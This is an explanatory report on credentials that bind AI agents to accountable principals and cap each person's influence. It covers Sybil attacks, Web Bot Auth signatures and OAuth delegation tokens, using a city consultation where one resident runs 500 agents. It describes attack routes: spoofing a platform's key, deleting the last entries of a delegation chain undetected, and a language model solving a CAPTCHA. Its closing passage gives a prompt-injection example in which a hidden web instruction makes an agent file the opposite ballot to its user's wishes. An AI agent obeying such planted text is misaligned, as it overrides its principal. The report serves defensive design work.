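# Delegation Credentials for AI Agents: Binding Agents to Accountable Principals and Limiting Each Principal's Influence

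## Agents, principals and the problem of one person with many identities

A delegation credential for an AI agent is signed evidence about the person or organisation behind the agent. When an agent files a form, places an order or casts a ballot, the website receives a series of network requests, which aren't enough to identify who the agent is acting for. One reason to want better evidence is that someone should answer for any damage an agent does. Another is to keep one person from being counted many times. Votes, funding rounds, free trials and reputation scores are mostly designed for participants who are each a separate person or organisation, but a person who runs 500 agents can appear as 500 participants.

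*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model inside software that has it repeatedly plan a step, act through the tools it has and observe the outcome. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Its operator is the company or person that runs the software. When someone asks a hosted assistant to book a flight, that person is the principal and the hosting company is the operator. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop is both. The agent itself can't be held accountable. As *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, it has no legal personhood and takes its identity from a human or organisational principal. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns participants' inputs into an outcome, such as a vote, an auction, a funding round or a quota of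 free requests.

### What a signature proves

Most of the evidence that agents can carry relies on digital signatures. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message. The check fails if even one letter of the message changes, so a valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message.

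Even when a signature is valid, the message may be false or the key may have been stolen. The signer may also have any number of other keys, since a computer can make a new key pair in a fraction of a second.

A credential is a statement about a holder, signed by an issuer. The holder keeps it and presents it to a verifier, who trusts the issuer and checks the signature. For example, a town registry might sign a statement that the owner of a certain public key lives in the town. The resident keeps the statement on a phone and presents it to a website running a local poll, which checks the signature. This check confirms only that the registry made the statement. The statement's reliability depends on the registry's procedure, such as whether a clerk inspects a passport or takes the applicant's word, and later cryptographic checks cannot correct for a careless procedure.

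### Four facts, and Ana's 500 agents

A credential might establish any of four facts about an agent, and it's easy to run them together:

- which operator runs it
- who authorized it, and for what
- whether a real person stands behind it
- how many times that person has already counted

Suppose a city of 10,000 residents holds a consultation on closing a street to cars. Each resident is allowed one ballot and may send an agent to file it. One resident, Ana, runs 500 agents, and each files a ballot. If every resident takes part and the city counts every ballot it receives, Ana casts 500 of 10,499 ballots, just under 5%. If only 2,000 residents take part, which is more realistic, she casts 500 of 2,499, about a fifth. That is enough to overturn a 60 to 40 split among the other 1,999 residents.

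Knowing the operator helps the city a little. If all 500 ballots come through one hosting company that signs its traffic, the city knows whom to complain to and can throttle or block that company. But the company may also host agents for several hundred other residents, and its signature looks the same on their ballots as on Ana's, so blocking it would shut them out too. If Ana runs the software herself, she is the operator and can make as many keys as she likes.

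Knowing who authorized each agent brings the city closer to limiting each person to one ballot. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the agent needs. All 500 of Ana's agents correctly pass these checks, because she authorized them all. But the city can now group their ballots under her name, keep one and drop the other 499.

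The drawback is that the city can now connect ballots to names. The grouping is also only as reliable as the identity it is based on. South and colleagues allow that identity to be anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity. If an email account is enough, Ana can open 500 of them and count as 500 people. Many agents today lack even this level of identification. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys, which don't distinguish one agent from another.

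Anonymous evidence that a real person stands behind an agent protects that person's privacy, but it doesn't show which agents belong to the same person. Each of Ana's 500 agents can truthfully carry the statement that a verified resident is behind it. Unless something links those statements, the city can't tell that the same resident is behind all 500.

The consultation needs to count each resident only once. If the city can tell that the resident behind a ballot has already voted, it can accept Ana's first ballot and reject the other 499 without knowing her name. Cryptographers make this possible with a nullifier, a value that repeats when the same holder returns in the same context. The city still knows only that some resident tried to vote 500 times. It can't write to her or fine her, and whether it can exclude her from the next consultation depends on the design.

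### Why keys alone cannot count people

Ana is carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one party takes part under many identities that the system counts as separate parties. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper about peer-to-peer networks. Such networks often keep copies of a file on several machines for safety, but the copies add no safety if those machines are really one machine under several names.

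The paper's model makes assumptions that favor the defender. Every message arrives within a bounded time, and nobody can break the cryptography. Some participants follow the rules, and others do whatever their computing resources allow. Participants learn about each other only through a shared broadcast channel. The model excludes direct physical links between them because a dedicated wire would already be a form of identification. An identity can be as simple as a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a public key. Nobody else can forge such an identity, and it persists from one message to the next, but the keys themselves don't show whether two of them belong to the same owner.

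Without a trusted authority, a participant can either test newcomers itself or rely on others it has already accepted. Douceur proves two limits on each approach, and these limits apply quite directly to the city.

The city could test applicants by setting a task that two parties could do but one could not. For example, it could send each applicant a random number *y* and ask for numbers *x* and *z* such that hashing the string *x*, *y*, *z* gives an output ending in *n* zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single hash. If Ana has ρ times the computing resources of the weakest machine the city is willing to admit, she can present ρ identities. So if the city wants to admit people with cheap phones, and Ana rents hardware 500 times as powerful, she can present 500 identities.

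Everyone must also take the test at the same time. If residents can register on different days, Ana can use the same machine to solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the city could make applicants store a large block of data and repeatedly ask for pieces of it. However, the test data would then fill most of everyone's disk.

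Residents who rely on others accept any newcomer for whom *q* accepted participants vouch. Once Ana controls *q* identities, they can vouch for as many more as she wants. With *q* = 3, she and two friends are enough. Even alone and with minimal hardware, she can obtain many identities if the honest residents don't coordinate the timing of their tests. She presents one identity to a group of *q* residents, passes their test, then reuses the same machine to present another identity to the next group. With |*C*| honest residents, she gets |*C*|/*q* identities, rounded down, or 3,333 for 9,999 residents and *q* = 3.

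Without a central authority, a system can prevent one participant from posing as many only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same time, and each new identity needs more vouchers than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur's lemmas prove that these conditions are necessary. His claim that no large system can meet them is a judgement, though it's hard to imagine a city meeting them, let alone the internet. The paper therefore concludes that a logically central authority has to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity.

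The authority may be implicit. Some of the networks in the paper identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change to the addressing system could remove the protection. Nor does having an authority solve the problem by itself. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the 2002 paper gives no method for ensuring one identity per entity, and that in practice somebody has to do this manually or in person. It adds that the authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

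A system can limit identities without an authority by requiring each identity to commit some scarce resource, such as computing power, storage or money. Each party can then hold identities in proportion to the resources it has. That may be fine for a computer network, but it wouldn't limit each resident to one ballot in a vote.

### What cheap agents change

Creating many identities doesn't require AI, since an ordinary script can open accounts in a loop. Websites have long relied on tests that people pass more easily than scripts do. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters or pictures, is a resource test in Douceur's sense, and the resource is a few seconds of human attention. Language models make that resource easy to supply. Agents are also easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues observe that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and that nobody can enforce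 the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows what happens when nothing limits how many agents one person can register. Within days it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that its database was publicly accessible. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* puts the number of human owners at about 17,000, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI rather than a person with a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million users (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Associated Press).

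The figure of 88 agents per owner is an average, and one researcher's test may have inflated it. If Nagli's million agents were part of the 1.5 million, they make up two-thirds of the total, and the rest come to about 30 per owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents, some 12%, posted or commented during its observation period.

Later data seem to show the opposite. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 106,916 handles on X (formerly Twitter) linked to agent profiles, found that 99.99% of them controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. The results probably differ partly because the two analyses counted different sets of agents. Wiz divided all registrations by the number of owners, whereas the later study started from agents with a handle, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*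 (2026) describes the link to a human as optional.

The conclusion about bot farms doesn't follow in any case, because a person can open several X accounts and claim one agent with each. *Form Without Function* classes 71.1% of the accounts as "ghost" accounts, and the median one has no followers. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which describes claiming an agent through X as a requirement, reports that 213 of 1,494 handles checked in August 2026 no longer resolved because they had been suspended, renamed or deleted. These figures don't prove fraud, since many curious people may have opened an account just to try the forum. But Moltbook relied on X to tell people apart, which X doesn't do.

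Behaviour is better evidence of concentration than the ownership records. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced 32% of an early collection of comments to four accounts. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers a single controller, though the comments varied enough in content that there may have been several operators. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, and a language model could get past the site's CAPTCHA. Li's case involved only four accounts, so limiting the number of identities would have done little without also limiting what each identity could do.

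Meta has since bought Moltbook. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who called Moltbook a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry establishes who authorized each agent, but it could correctly link 500 agents to Ana without determining how many ballots she gets.

### A cap, anonymity and accountability

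A mechanism sets a context within which it counts uses (here, the consultation), an epoch after which the count restarts (here, the weeks the consultation stays open) and a quota *k* (here, 1). A principal *p* runs *n* agents, a number the verifier cannot observe directly. Let *a* be the number of inputs from *p* that the mechanism accepts in that context and epoch. The central question is whether the evidence that agents carry can guarantee *a* ≤ *k* for every principal, however large *n* is, without revealing who *p* is. With no cap, Ana has *n* = 500 and *a* = 500. The city wants *a* = 1, but even then she could still have more than one person's influence by pressuring her neighbours.

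That question combines a cap with anonymity. A third aim is accountability, which means that Ana should face consequences if she breaks the rules. A scheme can meet any one of these aims without the others, and familiar arrangements each meet only some of them. If residents log in with a national identity card, the city gets a cap and accountability, but residents lose anonymity. An open web form with no login offers a fair degree of anonymity, but no cap or accountability. An operator's signature gives the city a company to complain to, but no cap on Ana.

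Now suppose a clerk at the town hall checks each resident off a list and lets them draw one numbered slip from a shuffled box, and each slip is good for one ballot. The city can then cap each resident at one ballot without knowing whose ballot is whose. A personhood credential is roughly a digital version of the slip. It shows that its holder is a real person with only one such credential from that issuer. But if a resident sells her slip to Ana, the city can't tell from the ballot that the slip was sold or who sold it.

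## Signed web traffic that identifies an agent's operator

The operator is the easiest of the four facts to establish, because a company can sign its agents' traffic without asking anything of its users. Most websites can't yet check who the operator is, however. A browser or agent fetches a page by sending an HTTP request, a text message that begins with labelled lines called headers. The User-Agent header names the software that sent the request, but the sender can write anything there. In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) describes Amazon's complaint against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser identifies itself as ordinary Chrome. Agents may also do this for reasons other than deception. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that an agent that drives a Chromium browser may need to announce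 itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

Network addresses are harder to fake, but they identify machines rather than operators. An operator can publish a list of the addresses its agents use, but if it rents servers, those addresses belong to the cloud company and little links them to the operator. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may carry a bad reputation from a previous user. Sites can also look up the name registered for an address, a check called reverse DNS, but Mark Nottingham of the network company Cloudflare cited operational problems with it, according to July 2025 minutes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), which develops internet standards. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each website, which works for a few partners but is impractical for the whole web.

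### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing automated requests. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google, and their draft builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing parts of an HTTP message. It works in four steps:

1. The operator generates a key pair and keeps the private key where its agents can sign with it.
2. It publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`).
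3. For each request, the agent's software signs chosen parts of the message and adds three headers: `Signature`, `Signature-Input` and `Signature-Agent`.
4. The website fetches the directory named in `Signature-Agent`, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature and its expiry time.

Suppose an agent on a hosted platform files a ballot in the city's consultation. With the long values shortened and the lines wrapped, its request might look like this:

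```
POST /consultation/ballot HTTP/1.1
Host: city.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mB3x...=:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://platform.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000300;
    keyid="poqk..."; nonce="n9p4..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNF...==:
```

- `Content-Digest` is a hash of the ballot. The signature doesn't cover the body of a message directly, so the platform signs this hash to protect the ballot from alteration.
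- `Signature-Agent` gives the domain that holds the platform's key directory. The label `sig1` ties the signature headers together.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the platform signed: the method (`POST`), the site (`@authority`, here the city's), the path, the hash of the ballot and the `Signature-Agent` entry.
- `created` and `expires` are times in seconds, here five minutes apart.
- `keyid` is a hash of the public key, so the city knows which key in the directory to use.
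- `nonce` is a random value meant for one use, and `tag` marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.

The city rebuilds the signed list from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. It also hashes the ballot and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.

An operator can sign much less than this. The draft requires the signature only to cover the site (or the full address) and the `Signature-Agent` entry, and to carry the two times, the key's hash and the tag. Such a minimal signature is valid for any request to the same site until it expires, so somebody who captured one could attach it to a different ballot. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which is still a long time in a poll. A nonce helps only if the city records every nonce and rejects repeats, which the draft doesn't require.

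The city must also remember which domain each key came from. Suppose it stored keys by `keyid` alone. Ana could publish a key on her own domain and send one honest request so that the city would store the key. She could then sign a second request with the same key but name the platform in `Signature-Agent`. The city would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute Ana's ballot to the platform. The platform would not notice, because nobody contacted its directory. The draft therefore has sites look up the address and the key as a pair.

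If a thief copies the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its directory, but sites keep accepting the thief's signatures until their stored copies expire. The draft's sample directory lets sites store copies for a day, and the draft has no faster way to revoke a key.

A site can't tell what an agent is for from its domain name alone. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a signature-agent card, a file in which the operator can give its agent's name, a contact address, the purpose of its visits and the request rate to expect. The card can also state whether a user triggers the requests or the software crawls on its own. Operators write their own cards, so a site has to treat the entries as unverified claims.

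### The standard and its users

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the IETF formed a working group that October. At first, the signing procedure and the key directory were in separate individual drafts, which carry no endorsement from the group. Meunier and Major merged them and last revised the merged draft on 18 August 2026. It became a working-group draft on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft is still in progress and expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

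The group is behind schedule. It was due to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational guidance in August, but in September the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed those milestones with no documents attached. More proposals may be coming, as *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a new coalition, which hasn't named its members, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

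Adoption has begun but is patchy. Google-Agent fetches pages when a user asks, and Google signs some of its requests under the name agent.bot.goog. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* notes that Google calls the protocol experimental and advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. Meta also seems to be testing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found signatures on a few requests from Meta's Muse agent and web indexer starting around 12 October 2026, with no announcement from Meta.

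Several smaller services also sign their requests. The vendor Fingerprint's *Detectable Bots Directory* lists AGI Agent, Anchor Browser, Apify's content crawler and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore browser as signed, although Fingerprint has paused its signature-based detection of AgentCore. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature for shopping.

Much of the checking happens on networks that sit between websites and their visitors. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes how the company fetches the directory and validates the signature on its own servers. Each customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the request. Cloudflare also verifies signatures, and *The age of agents* introduces its category of "signed agents" for software that works for end users rather than for a single company.

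Meunier and Major acknowledge that most HTTP requests still carry no signature. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that machines make 57.4% of requests. A site that blocked all unsigned automated requests today would lose a lot of traffic it wants.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major note that the site can't learn from the signature alone who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The site can tell that today's visitor controls the same address as last week's, even if it doesn't know whose address it is. If it already knows that the address belongs to Google, it has good evidence that Google sent the request.

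The protocol deliberately leaves out the principal. The charter announced in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025) puts end-user authentication out of scope. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and suggest keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service.

A request can carry more than one signature, but the extra signatures don't prove authorization. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The website can verify both signatures and see that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent. It still can't tell whether the agent, or Alice herself, authorized the browser to act on the agent's behalf.

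Suppose Ana's 500 agents share a platform, and therefore a signature, with the agents of 300 other residents. The city could cap the platform at 80 of these 800 ballots. If it picks the 80 at random, about 50 will be Ana's and about 30 will be from other residents, so her share of the platform's ballots stays at about 62.5%. If it takes the first 80 to arrive and her agents are quick, all 80 may be hers.

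Finer-grained keys help somewhat. Cloudflare describes registering separate public keys for the customers of Amazon's AgentCore, but notes that this doesn't identify individual users. If a customer is a company that runs a voting assistant, its key covers everyone who uses the assistant.

The Hashed User ID, which Rijo describes as a way for sites to act on one account behind a shared agent, comes closer to what the city needs. If all 500 of Ana's ballots carried the same hash, the city could keep one and drop the rest without learning her name. But Ana could still cast extra votes by opening several accounts on one platform or using several platforms, because the hash identifies an account rather than a person. The city would also have to trust each platform to report accounts honestly, and the platform would still know which account voted.

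Ana has even more freedom if she runs the software herself. Operators routinely put several keys in one directory when they replace an old key. Doing this gains her nothing if the city counts addresses, but she can have several addresses too. Meunier and Major advise giving each agent its own key and directory if sites need to tell them apart. The draft also lets an operator publish keys at an ordinary web address instead of the fixed path, so a single domain could hold 500 key files and give Ana 500 valid identifiers.

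The city could count each registered domain once. Ana would then have to buy 500 domains, which costs money but isn't hard. Everyone who publishes keys through the same hosting service would also share one vote. The draft isn't designed to stop an agent from abandoning one address and creating another. Its stated target is "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

### The dispute over gatekeeping

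If sites come to expect signatures, whoever decides which signatures to trust gains power over who can use the web. Balázs Nemethi raised this objection early, in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (2025). Nemethi accepts that signing each request is the right long-term approach, but argues that Cloudflare's version benefits its business by making the company both the arbiter of which agents to trust and their gateway to sites. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram raises a similar worry about Cloudflare's plan to approve agents as trusted.

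Several engineers at the working group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal had concerns that went beyond a single company. Minutes from the IETF (2025) record Daniel Gillmor's example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, that checks what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Gillmor added that if sites keep trying to catch bots that evade detection regardless, the net effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good proxy for behaviour and expected problems for independent actors with few resources, but not for commercial ones. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and deal with high traffic directly, without singling out particular bots. Nottingham, who had presented the case for the work, conceded that reputations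 build up over time and could concentrate the market.

The chairs skipped the detailed proposals that day and returned to basic questions. One of them, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

Supporters have several replies. Meunier told the meeting that one aim was to get bots fair access to the internet. Cloudflare argues that anyone can write a registry of trusted agents, much as anyone can publish a list of network addresses, and that website owners can choose among curators. Guerreiro and colleagues define a registry as a plain list of links that any public file server can host. Under its charter, the group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and its planned work includes guidance on the openness of the web. Meunier and Major add that a missing signature isn't evidence against the sender or grounds for a site to treat the request differently.

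These replies show that the protocol doesn't need a gatekeeper, but one may still emerge. Any operator with a domain can publish a key, but a valid signature from an unknown domain earns no particular treatment, and a site that leaves its bot policy to Cloudflare or Akamai may never look at another registry. A standard also can't prevent sites from penalising unsigned requests, especially when the charter lists different service levels for automated traffic among the reasons for the work. At the Montréal meeting, John Levine compared the problem to email, where reputation systems have had three decades to develop and still aren't perfect.

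Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, which would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and enforce rate limits without tying a request to a specific sender. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

The city would face the same dispute if it tried to use signatures against Ana. It could accept ballots only from a short list of trusted platforms, which would make her 500 homemade identifiers useless. But residents who run their own agents would then have to move to an approved platform, and Ana could do the same.

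## Tokens that record who authorized an agent and for what

To confirm that Ana wanted the ballot filed, the city needs evidence from Ana or from a service where she has logged in, because a platform's signature on the ballot doesn't show what she wanted. Two widely used standards already handle this kind of permission for ordinary apps.

OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to her account at another without sharing her password. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that requests a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar sends her to an authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request. The calendar then receives an access token, a string that it presents with each later request. The token can keep working when she is offline. OAuth alone doesn't identify her to the calendar. OpenID Connect adds this by having an OpenID Provider,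 such as Google, log her in and issue an ID token, a signed statement about her.

### One ballot, three tokens

South and colleagues keep the ID token as it is and add two more. The agent-ID token describes the agent, with anything from a unique identifier to a list of what the agent can and can't do. In one example, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, misses a video assessment and recommends a diagnosis without it. If an agent-ID token had listed that limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

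The delegation token is a statement the user signs to authorize a particular agent. It includes references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so that nobody can swap in a different user or agent.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to file her ballot. She first logs in to her OpenID Provider, which issues her ID token. She then registers the agent with the provider, although the company that hosts the agent could do this in the background when she creates it. Finally, she signs a delegation token. South and colleagues don't fix the field names, but the contents might look like this:

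```
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "id_token_hash": "Xk9v...",
  "act": { "sub": "ballot-agent-07" },
  "agent_token_hash": "p2Lq...",
  "aud": "https://city.example",
  "scope": "read:consultation file:ballot",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790003600,
  "jti": "d-90213",
  "revocation": "https://login.example/status/d-90213"
}
```

Ana is the principal, and `sub` (subject) is her identifier at the provider. The agent's identifier is under `act` (actor). The token is valid only at the city's site (`aud`, for audience), only for reading the consultation and filing a ballot (`scope`), and only during the hour between `iat` and `exp`. Each token has its own identifier, `jti`, and the last line is an address where the city can check whether Ana has withdrawn her permission.

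When the agent submits the ballot with all three tokens, the city checks the provider's signature on the ID token, confirms that the agent-ID token is valid, and checks Ana's signature on the delegation token. It recomputes the two hashes and compares them with the originals. It then checks the audience, the expiry time, the revocation address and whether the scope covers filing a ballot. An ordinary ID token doesn't contain a key for Ana to sign with, so the provider would also have to vouch that her signing key belongs to her account, a step the framework doesn't specify.

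### Writing down what an agent may do

The scope in this example is short because the city's site offers few actions. A scope would be much harder to write if Ana told her agent to "keep an eye on local planning and respond for me". The agent might need to read council papers, email an architect, join a residents' group or pay a fee for documents, and Ana can't list every step in advance.

South and colleagues separate the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use, such as files, accounts and web addresses. Structured permission languages suit resources well. A rule that makes a directory read-only is unambiguous, and ordinary software can enforce it without trusting the agent. But the lists of permissions get long, each system needs its own, and they work poorly for open-ended tasks. The agent could instead ask for approval whenever it is unsure, but people who see too many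 prompts start approving them without reading. Plain-language instructions are easiest for users, but terms such as "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts, and a language model may interpret them in a way the user didn't intend.

In the proposal, the user describes the limits in plain language, a language model turns the description into structured rules, and the user corrects and approves them. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model writes a rule that allows access to the project's directories and denies access to "financials2023". A server can then refuse to open that folder even if someone has tricked the agent into asking for it.

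That protection depends on the rules being right. In the example, a rule that names only "financials2023" might not cover a new folder for the following year, a problem South and colleagues call contextual drift. They also warn that a user may overlook a translation error, that an attacker may manipulate the model while it writes the rules, and that an outside service may have to enforce the rules. They leave testing the translation's reliability to future work, so the proposal does not yet have evidence of how often users would approve a wrong rule.

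Resource limits are the stronger half of the proposal, but they don't show what Ana wants. The city can use them to confirm that her agent is allowed to file a ballot, but not to check whether she told it to vote yes or no.

### Passing authority from agent to agent

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Ana's assistant might ask a second agent to fill in the form, and that agent might ask a third to translate a question. The city receives the ballot from the last agent in this chain and needs to trace that agent's authority back to Ana.

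One relevant standard already exists. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a service trades one token for another that it can use elsewhere. This document, also known as RFC 8693, has been an IETF Proposed Standard since January 2020. It distinguishes impersonation, where the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from Ana, from delegation, where the token identifies both. Delegation uses the `act` field shown above, and one `act` can contain another to list earlier agents:

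```
"sub": "user-4821",
"act": { "sub": "form-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }
```

Here the form-filling agent is acting for Ana, and the assistant acted before it. However, the exchange doesn't tightly link the old and new tokens. If Ana revokes the token she gave her assistant, the form-filling agent's token may keep working, because the protocol doesn't guarantee that revocations are passed on.

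The other proposals for agents are still individual drafts or research designs. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes making the user's approval of a specific agent part of the login. The app sends the user to an authorization server with a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent. The server can show her the app, the agent and the requested permissions. If she approves, it issues a single-use code tied to the user, app and agent. To exchange this code for an access token, the app must also send an `actor_token` that authenticates the agent, so a different agent can't use her approval. The server, not the user, signs the access token. The draft's stated aim is explicit consent, but it makes the consent screen optional. The draft expired on 26 February 2026.

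For longer chains, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the 2020 standard allows nested `act` fields but has no common rules for extending or validating them. In an earlier version, they wrote that prior actors under that standard "remain informational only". In their draft, either the authorization server alone vouches for the chain, or each agent also signs its own step. A deployment can show each recipient the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the latest agent. A recipient that sees only the latest agent learns less about other companies' workflows but can't base a decision on who acted earlier. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, also finds that existing specifications don't represent delegated agents consistently across token types.

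A chain also needs a rule about how much authority each agent can pass on. Under scope attenuation, an agent can pass on no more authority than it holds. Macaroons, a token format, enforce this with a keyed hash *H*. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *t*) for a token with identifier *t*. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "only at city.example", the holder computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passes on *t*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The next agent can add a restriction *c*₂ by computing *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂), but it can't remove *c*₁, because it would need *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. A verifier who knows *K* checks the token by repeating the calculation from the start.

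*AIP* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind paper proposed delegation tokens built on macaroons but supplied no protocol or implementation. *AIP* presents a protocol that combines tokens that narrow in scope with records of completed work. Otsuka and colleagues identify two obstacles to wider use: no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. Without one, a program can't easily determine whether one company's "submit forms" is narrower than another's "file ballot".

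Narrowing also restricts each token without limiting the total authority granted across tokens. If Ana's assistant may file one ballot, it could pass permission to file one ballot to each of 500 other agents, and no token would grant more than the one it came from. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a way for organisations to limit the total. Before an agent acts, the system reserves capacity against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit, then issues a single-use credential. This requires a shared record of how much authority remains, in addition to signatures.

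### A portable record, and a verified human at its root

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) instead presents the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps the whole history in a single token. The token starts with the principal's identifier, a description of what she authorized and the current session's identifier. Each agent then adds a numbered entry summarizing its action. The signature on each entry covers the original signature and all earlier entries, so changing the second of five entries invalidates that entry and the three after it.

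A verifier checks seven things: the protocol version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering, the signature on each entry, the maximum number of entries and the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, so it can work offline. According to Dalugoda, verifying a chain of ten entries takes under two milliseconds.

Because the verifier works offline, it doesn't check whether the principal has withdrawn her permission. The protocol relies on expiry instead, with a default of 24 hours. Dalugoda also claims that verification detects a removed entry, which is true for an entry in the middle of the chain but not for entries at the end, because each signature covers only what came before it. If an agent deletes the last two of five entries, the remaining three form a valid chain that passes all seven checks.

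Dalugoda acknowledges another weakness in version 0.1. The issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry proves that the issuer recorded a step, not that the named agent took it. Agents must either share the issuer's key, which would let any of them forge the history, or return to the issuer for each new entry. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in a later version, but every agent in the chain would still have to cooperate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that signing at each step gives strong evidence but isn't always enforceable when a chain mixes different systems.

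These records begin with an account or a key, which somebody other than the principal may have used. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes that a chain begin with proof of a biometric check on a live, identified person. This individual draft, dated August 2026, does not specify how to perform the check. The issuer signs a statement that the check took place, including when it happened and how reliable it was, and ties the statement to one event, such as the creation of a delegation chain. Every later token in the chain must preserve a reference to the statement. The city would have to follow that reference, check the signature and date, confirm that the statement is still valid, and reject the ballot if any check failed.

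The city would receive an opaque reference to the person, not a face scan or a name. Authorized parties could resolve that reference to a legal identity under separate disclosure rules. Zagarella describes this as confirming that an accountable person stands behind an action without learning who that person is.

The draft doesn't limit how many agents can descend from one check, so all 500 of Ana's agents could legitimately share the same verified root. If the city accepted one ballot per root, Ana might create another root with another check. The city could instead accept one ballot per opaque reference, if the issuer gave Ana the same reference every time. The draft doesn't require that, and using the same reference everywhere would make it easier for services to connect her activities, which the draft aims to prevent.

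### What a valid token can't show

Suppose another resident, Ben, tells his agent to read the arguments on both sides and vote against the closure. One page contains a hidden instruction for agents to vote in favor. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads. Ben's agent follows the instruction and files the wrong ballot. Every check still passes because his login is genuine, his token hasn't expired, and the agent has permission to file a ballot.

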